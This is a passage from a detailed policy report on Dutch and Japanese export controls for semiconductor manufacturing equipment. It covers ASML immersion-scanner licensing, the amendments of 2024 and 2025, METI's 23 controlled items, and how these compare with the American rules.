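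Licensed deliveries to China continued for four months after the order took effect. The government gave ASML a licence to ship the 2050i and 2100i during 2023, and the customers included Chinese chipmakers, which bought heavily that year. ASML warned them not to expect any more 2000-series machines from the start of 2024, according to The Star's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024), a Reuters report.

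On 1 January 2024, ASML announced in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) that the government had recently revoked part of the licence, affecting "a small number of customers in China". ASML did not name the customers or give a reason. The licence covered only shipments in 2023, so the revocation could have stopped only the last deliveries under it. ASML expected no material effect on its results for that year.

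The revocation is one of the few Dutch decisions on these machines that have become public. It confirms that the government had approved sales of ASML's best immersion scanners to Chinese customers after the order took effect, and that it was willing to reverse an approval within months. The order allowed the government to do this for reasons of foreign policy alone, but neither ASML nor the government has said which ground for withdrawal applied.

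In a note of 5 February 2024, which Reuters saw, Dutch trade minister Geoffrey van Leeuwen wrote that China was seeking foreign expertise, including Dutch expertise in lithography, to make its military development more self-sufficient. He said officials focus on "the risk of undesirable end use" when they review licences.

### The American claim over the 1970i and 1980i

The Dutch order had not required licences for the 1970i and 1980i, but the United States soon rejected that choice. On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a zero de minimis limit for certain immersion scanners, effective a month later. After talks with American officials, ASML said the rule covered "mid critical" immersion scanners for a limited number of advanced fabs.

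For almost ten months after the rule took effect, whether ASML needed a licence depended on both the model and the buyer. It needed a Dutch licence to send a 2050i to any fab outside the EU, and an American licence to send a 1980i to a Chinese fab that made advanced logic chips. Neither rule required a licence for a 1980i going to a fab that made only 28-nanometre chips.

The Star reported that members of the Dutch parliament asked what this meant for national sovereignty and that ASML struggled to keep up with two sets of requirements. The Dutch government ended the overlap in September 2024 by putting both models on its own control list, which exempted them from the American rule. The US Commerce Department updated its rules on 5 September, and Trade Minister Reinette Klever published the Dutch amendment the next day, with American wording in the passages on lithography.

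The amendment, published in the Staatscourant as *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), took effect on 7 September. According to the explanatory note, the one-day notice was meant to spare the industry considerable disadvantages. Licences already in force remained valid. In a smaller change, the amendment lowered a temperature threshold in one of the deposition entries from 45 to 30 degrees Celsius, which can bring more machines under the controls.

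From then on, ASML applied to the Dutch government instead of the American one for licences to export the 1970i and 1980i. The Dutch control covered every buyer outside the EU, including fabs that make only older types of chip, so it was broader than the American rule it replaced. But it was also potentially more lenient, because Dutch officials decide case by case, while American officials normally refuse applications for advanced Chinese-owned fabs. ASML called the switch a "technical change" and expected no effect on its finances. It apparently expected the Dutch government to approve most of the sales that had previously needed no licence.

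Klever instead attributed the decision to security, saying in the Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) that technological advances had increased the risks of exporting this equipment. Her explanation may be true, since Chinese chipmakers had shown by then what they could do with multi-patterning. But the 1980i was not new, and the timing fits the American rule much better than any change in technology. The Netherlands regained the power to decide on these exports by adopting a control it had left out of its 2023 order.

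### The two amendments of 2025

Klever's second amendment extended the order to equipment used alongside scanners and left the scanner thresholds unchanged. She signed it on 13 January 2025, and it took effect on 1 April. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) adds inspection machines that can find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller on 300-millimetre wafers, and some machines that measure overlay to within half a nanometre. It also adds two kinds of cleaning equipment, seven kinds of deposition equipment, and software that optimises the patterns on DUV reticles.

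Another new entry covers equipment designed to raise the number of wafers a listed scanner processes per hour by at least 1 percent. The earlier versions sorted scanners only by the quality of their patterns. Speed also matters because multi-patterning requires more passes through the scanner for each wafer, and a faster machine makes up for some of the lost time. The entry can apply to upgrades for scanners already in China, and other entries cover parts and software.

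The amendment of November 2025 changed the legal position of ASML's best immersion scanners without changing whether they need a licence. On 8 September the European Commission had added many of the products on the Dutch list to the common EU list, with effect from 15 November. The Dutch government then removed them from its own order. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025), published on 24 November and backdated to the 15th, gives the result:

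- Scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less moved to the EU list, as did the three original deposition entries and EUV pellicles.
- Scanners with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres stayed on the Dutch list, along with the throughput upgrades and the other equipment added in April.

ASML still applies to Dutch customs for both groups, and customs converted its existing licences where necessary. The change matters more for exports from other member states. A fab in Germany now needs a licence under EU law to sell a used 2000i to a buyer in China. The Dutch order would not apply to a used 1980i sold by the same fab, because it covers only exports from the Netherlands. The fab would need a licence only if Germany had its own rule or imposed a requirement on that particular sale.

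### The expected number of applications

The explanatory notes include forecasts of how many licences companies would apply for. The forecasts cover all the equipment in each version, so the 2023 figures include deposition machines as well as scanners.

| In force from | Immersion scanners covered | Expected applications |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2023 | overlay of 1.50 nm or less | 24 at first, then 20 a year |
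| 7 September 2024 | also above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm | 9 more at first, then 5 a year |
| 1 April 2025 | no change | no figure |
| 15 November 2025 | 1.50 nm or less moves to the EU list; the rest stays on the Dutch list | no figure |

These numbers are low for a company that earns billions of euros a year in China, but one licence can cover many machines. The licence that the government partly revoked covered two models and several customers. Twenty applications a year could therefore cover far more than twenty scanners, so the forecasts are of little use for estimating sales. They do show that the government expected little paperwork. It estimated that the first version would cost all the companies together between €20,000 and €54,000 a year, far less than the price of a scanner.

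### How officials decide

When Klever extended the order in 2024, the government stressed that it would assess each application individually, "so this is not an export ban". Sjoerdsma said much the same in 2026. A licence requirement prohibits a sale only until the government approves it, and its practical effect can range from a formality to a complete halt, depending on how officials decide.

The licensing criteria appear in the March 2023 letter that announced the controls. For each application, the Dutch government assesses the risk to three goals: keeping Dutch goods out of undesirable end uses, such as military deployment; avoiding undesirable long-term strategic dependence; and preserving Dutch technological leadership. Officials look at the product and its possible uses, the end user and the country of destination.

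A Chinese destination can therefore count against an application even though the order does not mention China. The government could also refuse a licence for a sale to a purely civilian Chinese chipmaker, because two of the three goals are not directly connected with military use. The goal of technological leadership can support either granting or refusing a licence, since a refusal keeps advanced machines away from potential competitors but also reduces the sales that fund ASML's research.

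The form of the licence also affects how much the government checks. The foreign ministry described the system in written answers to Nieuwsuur (2025), a Dutch public television programme investigating exports to China. An individual licence covers one transaction, and the government knows the product, its value, the end user and the end use in advance. A global licence covers a series of deliveries up to a set value and lasts a year. It usually names the recipients, and the government vets them.

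Some global licences, however, name no recipients and leave part of the vetting to the exporter, which must have an approved internal compliance programme. These licences exclude military users and uses. In October 2025, 41 companies held 55 global licences for China. The ministry did not name the companies, so it is not known whether ASML was among them or which type of global licence they held.

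ASML told Nieuwsuur (2025) in written answers that suppliers cannot assess whether a Chinese chipmaker should fall under export controls and that national security is the responsibility of governments. If ASML does hold a global licence without named recipients, that position would be hard to reconcile with its duties under the licence.

After the government grants a licence, customs inspects some shipments, chosen by risk, and periodically audits companies with global licences. Both checks focus on the exporter, so they can show whether ASML shipped the right machine to the right address but reveal little about what the customer makes with it several years later.

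### What is known of approvals and refusals

The Dutch government has not published how many licences it has granted or refused for immersion scanners. Its annual report, *Dutch export control policy on strategic goods in 2023* (2025), gives only totals for all dual-use goods and destinations: 898 licences worth almost €21 billion and 14 refusals worth €16.72 million. The government withholds details of refusals because they could reveal what Dutch intelligence knows about attempts to acquire sensitive goods.

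The refusals almost certainly do not include a new immersion scanner, since one costs more than the combined value of all 14 rejected applications. This does not prove that the government approved every scanner in 2023, because the published figures may leave these machines out. In January 2025 the foreign ministry told Reuters that it did not disclose licences for DUV machines on the national list, as The Edge Malaysia reported. The ministry argued that such figures could easily be traced to specific companies and would reveal commercial secrets.

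The 2023 figures for Dutch dual-use goods omit ASML's sales under the national list. They rank China sixth among destinations, with €253 million, but Reuters calculated that it would have ranked first if those sales had been included. Frank Slijper of PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that monitors arms exports, criticised the policy and said that more secrecy was in nobody's interest.

Seven months later the ministry told Nieuwsuur that its public list of dual-use licences was complete, including for China. This conflicts with its answer to Reuters unless the ministry had since changed its practice or meant only goods on the EU list. The Reuters answer is more credible for the period up to January 2025, because in it the ministry specifically discussed the DUV machines and explained why it left them off the list.

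Other totals are no more informative. The ministry counted 740 dual-use licences for China in the five years to October 2025, but that figure covers every kind of dual-use product. It also includes licences for Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, where ASML has major customers. The ministry declined to say how many applications it had refused. A Dutch government ministry note (2025) values all individual and global licences in 2024 at €34 billion, well above the previous year, but does not separate out scanners. The European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts* (2026) lists 487 refused transactions across the EU in 2024, again for all dual-use goods.

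Even an exact count of refusals could understate how strict the policy is, because a company that expects a refusal may never apply. Before 2024, ASML told its Chinese customers not to count on getting more 2000-series machines. The licensing requirement seems to have worked much like a ban on those models from January 2024, whether because the Dutch government refused applications or because ASML stopped submitting them.

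ASML's 1970i and 1980i immersion scanners have needed a Dutch licence for export to China since September 2024. In June 2026 the trade journalist van Gerven (2026), in *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*, described ASML's exports of immersion scanners to China as only partially restricted. Any continued sales of the two models there imply that the government approves at least some licence applications. ASML says it exports only what needs no licence or has a valid one. The number of approvals and the fabs they cover remain secret.

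It is hard to infer licensing decisions from individual deliveries. In one case, Nieuwsuur found that a quantum research academy in Shenzhen had received a DUV machine from ASML in 2024, and concluded that the ministry must have granted a licence. But the machine may not have needed one, because the order does not cover dry DUV scanners and did not cover the 1980i until September 2024. ASML instead said that the five shipments on Nieuwsuur's list contained older, generic parts and materials that needed no licence. The ministry refused to comment on individual companies.

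It has kept to that refusal in the dispute over whether an EUV machine reached China. In July 2026, Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* that the authorities act when there are grounds for enforcement and that there were none at the time. He would not say whether the United States had shared any evidence.

The move to the EU list may eventually make part of the licensing record public. The ministry told Reuters that it must disclose licences for goods the EU considers sensitive, and since 15 November 2025 these have included the 2000i and later models. By the same reasoning, it could still keep licences confidential for the 1970i and 1980i, the models it is more likely to approve for China.

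## Japan's 23 controlled items and the choice not to name China

Japanese companies supply machines for nearly every step of chipmaking, so Japan's list is much broader than the first Dutch order. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published a draft rule on 31 March 2023 and the final version on 23 May, and the rule took effect on 23 July. It added 23 items that need an export licence for every destination. The rule does not mention China, but METI's licensing procedure sets stricter requirements for exports to China than for exports to 42 other countries and territories.

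### The legal change

The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires exporters to obtain a licence for certain goods. A cabinet order lists the categories, and a ministerial ordinance gives the technical specifications. The cabinet order already had a category for chipmaking and testing equipment, so METI only had to amend the ordinance. *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, 2023) counts 10 types of such equipment before the amendment and 33 after it. As in the Netherlands, the change needed no vote in parliament.

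METI's *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2023), a summary of the amendment, gives its aims as preventing military use of the equipment and supplementing the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries agree on a common list of arms and dual-use goods to control. METI adds that it took account of recent export controls in "countries concerned", presumably the United States and the Netherlands. The amendment also covers software for using the machines and the technology needed to design or make them.

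### The 23 items

| Step | Items | Equipment covered |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 3 | Machines that remove residues in a vacuum, strip surface oxides before the next step, or treat a wafer's surface before drying it |
| Deposition | 11 | Machines for films of cobalt, tungsten, molybdenum and ruthenium, for insulating layers, for silicon crystal growth and for the mirrors of EUV masks |
| Annealing | 1 | Heat treatment that removes voids from thin films |
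| Lithography | 4 | Immersion scanners, resist coating and developing machines for EUV, EUV pellicles, and machines that make those pellicles |
| Etching | 3 | Dry etching for three-dimensional transistors, wet etching of silicon-germanium, and etching of deep, narrow holes |
| Inspection | 1 | Machines that check EUV masks |

One of the ordinance's etching items covers wet etching machines that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon. Chipmakers use such machines to make the newest kind of transistor, in which the gate, the part that switches the current, surrounds several thin sheets of silicon. To make the sheets, they grow alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium and then dissolve the silicon-germanium. The liquid must leave the silicon almost untouched, or the sheets come out too thin.

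Another etching item matters more for memory chips, which store data in cells along deep vertical holes. It covers certain machines that can etch openings less than 100 nanometres wide in insulating material to a depth of more than 30 times their width. For a hole 90 nanometres wide, that means a depth of more than 2.7 micrometres. Such a hole is difficult to keep straight because the reactive gas has to reach the bottom without etching the sides.

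Deposition machines make up almost half the list. One item covers machines that fill the gaps between a chip's metal wires with insulation, if the gaps are less than 25 nanometres wide and more than 50 nanometres deep. It applies only to insulation with a relative permittivity below 3.3, compared with about 3.9 for ordinary silicon dioxide. Lower permittivity reduces the electrical interference between neighbouring wires, which would otherwise slow the chip as wires are placed closer together.

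Five of the 23 items serve only EUV lithography. Because China has no EUV scanners from ASML, controls on EUV items such as pellicles and mask inspection tools do little to limit what its fabs can produce today, though they could still slow a Chinese attempt to build an EUV production line. Chinese fabs have more immediate uses for the listed immersion scanners and the machines for deep etching and metal deposition.

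According to CISTEC's *半導体製造装置23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), a commentary from a Japanese non-profit that advises exporters, one deposition item on Japan's list covered about 95 percent or more of the American entry 3B090. The other ten deposition items covered machines that 3B090 did not control at all, although American firms still faced the broader end-use control.

Nordot, a news platform, reported that about 10 Japanese companies were likely to be affected. Hamamoto (2026), in *Export Control Guide for Semiconductor Equipment Makers*, names Tokyo Electron, Screen, Nikon and Canon as the leading ones. Tokyo Electron is the most exposed because it has a wide product range, and Nikon is the only Japanese maker of immersion scanners. Canon's scanners are dry and cannot meet the 45-nanometre resolution criterion, which Japan calculates with the same formula as the Netherlands. Lasertec,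 a smaller company, specialises in inspecting EUV masks.

### Additions since 2023

METI has amended the chip-related part of its list three times since then, though the latest amendment added no chipmaking machines.

| In force | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 8 September 2024 | Electron microscopes for imaging chips; technology for gate-all-around transistors; revised thresholds for 7 of the 23 items |
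| 28 May 2025 | Ten new entries for chipmaking equipment; software for multi-patterning and for DUV mask design; tighter thresholds for some existing items |
| 14 February 2026 | Modules and equipment containing large programmable chips |

The 2024 amendment brought Japan's controls closer to the American rules. METI (2024) said it had revised the thresholds to secure a level playing field. CISTEC (2024) noted that the changes affected one lithography item, four deposition items and two cleaning items, and followed existing American parameters. They took effect one day after the Dutch controls on the NXT:1970i and 1980i and two days after the updated American rules, which strongly suggests that the three governments coordinated.

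Closer alignment probably loosened Japan's control on immersion scanners. The 2023 scanner item had no overlay limit, so it covered every immersion scanner that met the resolution criterion. METI's later entry for scanner upgrades uses an overlay limit of 2.4 nanometres, the same upper limit as in the Dutch order. If the 2024 revision added that limit to the scanner item, as seems likely, it removed the oldest immersion machines from the list.

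The 2025 amendment was the largest. METI published a draft in January, and CSIS's *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2025), a translation of parts of it, describes it as more specific and technically detailed than the earlier controls. METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）* (2025) gives the final specifications. Among the new entries are:

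- inspection machines that find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller on patterned 300-millimetre wafers;
- some machines that measure overlay to within half a nanometre;
- equipment designed both to bring an immersion scanner within the resolution and overlay limits and to raise a listed scanner's output by at least 1 percent;
- imprint lithography machines, which press a pattern into the resist instead of projecting it, with an overlay of 4 nanometres or less;
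- annealing machines that heat a wafer above 1,000 degrees Celsius for less than 2 milliseconds.

The inspection, overlay and output figures match those in the Dutch amendment that took effect eight weeks earlier. The entry on imprint machines affects Canon, which sells them as a cheaper alternative to conventional scanners.

METI also made some of the 2023 items harder to avoid by redesigning a machine. Several had covered only deposition machines that keep wafers in a near-vacuum or an inert gas between steps, and METI removed that condition. It also extended the licence requirement for dry etching machines with fast gas valves to slower and simpler models, raising the maximum switching time from 300 to 500 milliseconds and lowering the required number of temperature zones from 20 to 10.

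The 2026 amendment closes a gap for programmable chips shipped inside larger products. METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正* (2025) lists no new chipmaking tools. METI opened another draft for comment on 19 October 2026. Hamamoto (2026), in *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Explained*, found no newly promulgated change to the list as of 6 November.

### How licensing separates China from other buyers

CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* pointed out that the 2023 list applies regardless of destination, although much of the press presented the rule as a measure against China. The kind of licence an exporter can get, however, depends on where the machine is going.

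An exporter normally needs an individual licence for each shipment. METI also issues bulk licences, which cover many shipments. A general bulk licence is available for METI's most trusted destinations. A special general bulk licence covers more countries, but the exporter must have an internal compliance programme. A specific bulk licence covers repeated sales to the same buyer, with which the exporter must have a continuing business relationship. Nakagawa and colleagues set out which licences METI planned to offer for the 23 items:

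| Destination | Bulk licences for the machines | Bulk licences for technology to design and make them |
|---|---|---|
| Most trusted countries, including the United States | General or special general | Specific |
| Other favoured destinations | Special general | Specific |
| China and others in its group | Specific | Specific |
| North Korea and others in its group | None | None |

Under these rules, Tokyo Electron could use an existing bulk licence to send a listed etching machine to Samsung in South Korea. To send the same machine to Samsung's factory in Xi'an, China, it would need an individual licence or a specific bulk licence for that buyer, because the procedure depends on the destination rather than the owner. Technology for designing and making the machines is more sensitive, so even exports to American recipients do not qualify for the simplest licences.

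According to CISTEC, METI arrived at the 42 favoured destinations by taking the 42 Wassenaar participants, removing Russia and Japan itself, and adding Taiwan and Singapore. The remaining countries, about 160 in all, include China but also Israel, which has advanced chip production. China is therefore at the same disadvantage as most other countries.

Yasutoshi Nishimura, then the economy minister, said that exports to these 160 countries would need individual licences, and Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) reported the same for China. Both statements simplified the rules, because exports to China also qualify for specific bulk licences. *Japan’s New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect*, a guide by the law firm Hogan Lovells, confirms that this option existed once the rules were in force. A Chinese fab that regularly buys from a Japanese toolmaker could in principle receive many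 machines under one licence.

To get an individual licence, the exporter must identify the end user and provide documents such as the contract, purchase order and plant layout drawings. These can help METI judge which production line a machine is for. Exporting without a licence can bring up to ten years in prison and, for a company, a fine of one billion yen or five times the value of the goods, whichever is higher.

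The Dutch order requires a licence for exports outside the EU and leaves any distinction between those destinations to the officials who assess each application. Japan requires a licence for every destination, but it publishes the country grouping that puts China at a disadvantage. Both governments can call their lists country-neutral because the unequal treatment occurs in licensing.

### Reasons for not naming China

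Nishimura denied in March 2023 that Japan had a particular country in mind or was following the American rules of October 2022. He said the purpose was to check more closely whether a buyer might put the equipment to military use. That explains why the rule covers more than one destination, but not why the most advanced machines became a concern just after the United States had asked Japan to restrict them. American pressure better explains the timing.

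Legal tradition is a more convincing explanation for the wording. Japan's list already described goods by their technical features and left distinctions between countries to licensing, so METI could add 23 items in the same form without changing the act or the cabinet order. But Japanese law did not require this form, and it also lets the government name countries. The act allows controls on certain goods to certain countries, according to Nakagawa and colleagues. The cabinet order has an entry that names Russia and Belarus, which the government amended in October 2026.

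Neutral wording also suits Japan's plans for the Wassenaar list, because other governments can adopt a technical description without also adopting Japan's view of China. The Dutch experience supports this reasoning, since the EU added many items from the Dutch national list to its common list in 2025. Nishimura said that Japan would work with its partners to have the 23 items reflected in the Wassenaar list. Wassenaar decides by consensus, so Russia can block additions. In April 2024 a METI advisory committee proposed that like-minded countries introduce controls ahead of the full group once the technical discussion was mature, CISTEC reports.

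Trade law may also have influenced the wording, although Nishimura did not mention it in the answers that CISTEC recorded. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade requires World Trade Organization members to treat one another equally in export formalities and restricts the use of export licences to limit trade. A rule that named China would be an obvious target for a complaint. Neutral wording gives only limited protection, since Japan openly offers easier licences to 42 destinations, and a licence requirement can restrict trade even if it applies to everyone. In a dispute, Japan would probably still have to rely on the agreement's national security exception.

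Japan may also have feared retaliation, because Japanese toolmakers earn much of their revenue in China. China's commerce ministry still protested on 23 May 2023, the day METI promulgated the rule, even though the rule did not name China. The ministry called it an abuse of export controls and a departure from trade rules, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Takes Issue With Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls* (2023). It is impossible to test whether an explicit ban would have provoked a harsher response. China's later curbs on Japanese organisations are weak evidence either way, since Wang (2026), in *Export curbs issued against Japanese entities with military connections*, links them to Japanese remarks on Taiwan.

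Legal tradition and the Wassenaar plan have the most support in the record of these explanations. Trade law and fear of retaliation fit the government's interests, but the evidence for them is circumstantial.

### Diversion through third countries

If the rule covered only China, a trading company in Malaysia could order a listed machine and resell it there, and the Japanese exporter would need no licence unless another control applied. Under the actual rule, the exporter must apply to METI, which can ask who will use the machine and where.

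This protection has limits. METI does not review each shipment in advance when an exporter uses a bulk licence, and the destinations eligible for the easier licences include Singapore and Taiwan, both major chipmaking centres. Japan also generally does not control re-exports. If a factory in Singapore lawfully buys a Japanese machine and later sells it to a Chinese company, it does not need METI's permission, although Singapore's own law may apply. According to Hogan Lovells, METI can arrange, case by case, for the exporter to report a later re-export. All-destination licensing therefore guards mainly against diversion at the time of the first sale.

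### Evidence on approvals and refusals

Japan's rule has no equivalent of the American presumption of denial. Nishimura said in 2023 that the rule was not an embargo and that METI might approve a sale if there was no concern about military use. METI could therefore become stricter or more lenient without changing the published rules, for example in response to American pressure or a dispute with China.

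There is very little public evidence of how METI has used this discretion. None of its notices on the list changes gives the number of licences it has granted or refused for exports of the 23 items to China. Its advisory subcommittee on export control discussed the current situation in April 2026, but the published summary, *産業構造審議会 通商・貿易分科会 安全保障貿易管理小委員会（第19回）議事要旨* (2026), lists only the participants and the agenda.

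Nishimura's forecast that the effect on Japanese companies would be limited does not show how readily METI would approve applications for China. He said that the controls targeted "extremely advanced" technology, so he may have expected few sales to need a licence. In that case, the effect could be limited even if METI refused nearly every application for China.

Hamamoto writes that individual licences for advanced equipment are hard to get if the destination is China. He works for a company that sells export-control software and may know how exporters experience the system, but he cites no cases or figures. As in the Netherlands, even a count of refusals would miss sales for which exporters never apply for a licence. Hogan Lovells says exporters commonly consult METI informally when they are unsure whether they need approval. Officials could discourage an application at that stage.

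## Which machines each country's list covers

For several kinds of machine, the Dutch and Japanese lists are now wider than the American list because they apply to every foreign buyer. The American rules are stricter mainly about which Chinese fabs may buy and how officials treat applications. Supporters of the MATCH Act usually argue that allied toolmakers face weaker rules than American ones. *PRIMER* (2026), a briefing on the bill by the Vandenberg Coalition, an American foreign-policy group, correctly states that companies from countries such as the Netherlands and Japan "do not have the same restrictions", but this does not mean the allied lists are shorter.

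### The lists in late 2026

The American list has had two tiers since December 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect. Most machines in the upper tier need a licence for China, Macau and other countries under American arms embargoes. Machines in the lower tier need one only for certain customers, mainly organisations marked "footnote 5" on the Entity List. The bureau gives this mark to organisations it believes support, or could support, advanced chip production in China.

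The Netherlands applies both its own order and the common list in the European Union's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025) to exports to countries outside the EU. Japan applies its list to all destinations. In the Dutch column of the table, "everywhere" means everywhere outside the EU.

| Step | Machine or software | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | EUV scanners | Some destinations | Everywhere | Everywhere |
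| Lithography | Immersion scanners, overlay of 1.50 nm or less | Some destinations | Everywhere | Everywhere |
| Lithography | Immersion scanners, overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm | Some customers | Everywhere | Everywhere |
| Lithography | Resist coating machines for EUV | Some destinations | Not controlled | Everywhere |
| Deposition | Certain machines for cobalt, tungsten and ruthenium films | Some destinations | Everywhere | Everywhere |
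| Etching | Dry etching with gas valves faster than 300 milliseconds and at least 20 temperature zones | Everywhere, with exceptions for partners | Everywhere | Everywhere |
| Etching | Dry etching with slower valves (up to 500 milliseconds) or fewer zones (10 to 19) | Some customers | Not controlled | Everywhere |
| Etching | Deep, narrow holes for memory chips, including cryogenic machines | Some customers | Everywhere, but only some models | Everywhere |
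| Annealing | Heating for a few milliseconds or less | Some customers | Not controlled | Everywhere |
| Cleaning | Dry removal of surface oxides | Some customers | Everywhere | Everywhere |
| Inspection and measurement | Detection of defects of 21 nm or smaller; overlay measurement to within 0.5 nm | Some customers | Everywhere | Everywhere |
| Lithography software | Optimisation of DUV mask patterns | Some customers | Everywhere | Everywhere |
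| Lithography software | Chip design for multi-patterning | Some customers | Not controlled | Everywhere |
| Components | Parts specially designed for listed machines | Some destinations or customers | Everywhere | Everywhere for some, such as EUV pellicles |

The table compares only the lists. The American end-use control also requires a licence for machines that are not on any list if they are going to a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips.

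Cryogenic etching machines chill the wafer, which helps keep a deep hole straight. The American and European entries do not define etching machines by temperature, so a cryogenic model needs a licence only if it meets another criterion. In the United States and Japan, that criterion is the shape of the holes the machine can etch. The EU entry instead covers machines with a pulsed power source, fast gas valves and a wafer holder with at least 20 separately controlled temperature zones. A manufacturer could build a capable cryogenic machine that lacks one of these parts and so falls outside the EU entry.

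Some of the Dutch entries are recent. A table in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) converts old Dutch licence codes into EU ones. It shows no Dutch predecessor for most of the EU's entries on cobalt, tungsten and ruthenium deposition, so they appear to have been new for Dutch exporters in November 2025, three years after the first American controls on such machines. However, the government counted only two new products and knew of no company in the Netherlands that made or exported them.

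The same change made the rules on technology, meaning the know-how behind a machine, inconsistent. The Dutch order covers technology needed to develop, produce or use the older 1970i and 1980i scanners. The EU entry that now applies to the more capable scanners covers technology for development and production but does not mention use. On the wording alone, know-how for operating the more capable scanners is less tightly controlled than for the older ones.

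### Allied lists that were wider in 2023

The older multilateral control list did not cover immersion scanners because its resolution formula used 0.35 for k₁, while the newer test uses 0.25. Both tests set the limit at 45 nanometres. Under the older test, an immersion scanner's calculated resolution is 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nanometres, which is above the limit. Under the newer one, it is about 36. The EU list still has both tests. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* explains that the EU gives "500 series" numbers to items that the multilateral regimes have not agreed on.

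Japan adopted the stricter calculation on 23 July 2023 and the Netherlands on 1 September. The corresponding American rule did not take effect until 17 November. For almost four months, Japan required licences for immersion scanners that were not on the American list, and the Netherlands did so for eleven weeks.

After that date, the American and Dutch lists each covered sales that the other did not. The American list included the 1970i and 1980i, but only for China and a limited group of other countries. The Dutch list left out both models but applied to all buyers outside the EU. The American list was wider for sales to China, the subject of the dispute, until the Netherlands added the two models in September 2024.

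The October 2023 rule also reorganised the rest of the American list. Covington's *US Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) reports that the bureau abolished entry 3B090, moved its contents into two existing entries, added more types of equipment and extended the controls to more destinations. The additions included machines for growing silicon crystal layers, coating wafers with EUV resist and cleaning wafers, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Japan had listed all three kinds in July, three months before the American rule.

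The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped one item from the 2022 list, machines that deposit very thin cobalt layers by physical means. A commenter had pointed out that chipmakers had used such machines for more than a decade, including for 65-nanometre chips, and the bureau agreed that the entry was poorly targeted. The MATCH Act would control these machines again, since it covers all cobalt deposition equipment regardless of performance.

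### The American changes of December 2024

In October 2023 the bureau judged that, with limited exceptions, the newly listed machines were used only to make advanced logic chips, Baker McKenzie reports. Just over a year later it moved seven types to the lower tier because fabs also used them to make older chips. These included the less advanced immersion scanners, machines for etching deep holes, and some annealing, cleaning and deposition equipment.

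This move made the allied lists wider than the American one for ordinary Chinese customers. Under these rules, Lam Research can sell a machine for dry oxide removal without a licence to a Chinese fab that makes only older chips and is not on the Entity List. Tokyo Electron needs a METI licence to sell a comparable machine on Japan's list, whoever the buyer is.

The bureau also added many new items. The allies adopted many of them within six months, through the Dutch amendment of April 2025 and the Japanese amendment of May 2025. Some Dutch entries use the same figures as the American ones. One covers machines that line the holes of a memory cell with an insulator whose dielectric constant is above 40, if the holes are at least 200 times as deep as they are wide.

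Other additions have no counterpart on the Dutch or EU lists. The most important concern through-silicon vias, vertical wires that run through a chip so that manufacturers can stack several chips. High-bandwidth memory, which AI processors need in large quantities, is built this way. The American list covers machines that etch the holes for these wires if they meet three conditions:

- the holes are at least 10 times as deep as they are wide;
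- the machine removes more than 7 micrometres of silicon a minute;
- its results vary by less than 2 percent.

The American list also covers machines that thin the back of the wafer to expose the finished wires. Other American entries with no Dutch or EU match include some machines that implant ions, cleaning machines that dry wafers with carbon dioxide, and instruments that measure a wafer's shape before it enters the scanner.

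Most of these omissions probably have little effect in the Netherlands, which has no leading maker of etching or cleaning machines. When the Dutch government extended its list in 2025, it noted in the Staatscourant that very few Dutch companies exported the equipment concerned. A missing entry matters more in Japan, where Tokyo Electron competes directly with American suppliers. Japan's 2023 list had no item for through-silicon vias either.

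Counting entries is a poor way to compare the three lists, because a single entry on immersion scanners affects billions of euros of sales, while Dutch controls on resist coating machines would restrict hardly anyone.

### Items, customers and licensing policy

Two countries can treat the same sale differently for three reasons. An item gap exists when one country lists a machine and the other does not. A customer gap exists when one country restricts sales to a particular fab, including sales of unlisted machines, and the other does not. A policy gap exists when both require a licence but one government refuses applications that the other would approve. People who say that allied controls are narrower than American ones usually do not distinguish between these gaps.

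The widest gap is in controls based on the customer. The American end-use control covers even general-purpose equipment if it is going to an advanced Chinese fab. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan has a comparable control, partly because of how their export laws work. One commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2023 that allies were very unlikely ever to restrict such equipment, and that China could easily obtain it anyway. The bureau answered only that it prioritizes coordinating with other governments.

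American exporters have to work out which fabs count as advanced. Several asked the bureau to publish a full list, arguing that two companies could reach different conclusions about the same fab and that the more cautious one would lose the sale. The bureau said it would name more organisations on the Entity List but that exporters would still have to check the rest themselves.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security made the test stricter. If a fab for older chips has a physical connection to a building that makes advanced ones, the exporter must treat both as advanced unless it can show otherwise. The bureau also replaced the 18-nanometre limit for DRAM, because chipmakers could increase memory density without crossing it. DRAM now counts as advanced if its memory cells are smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or it stores more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

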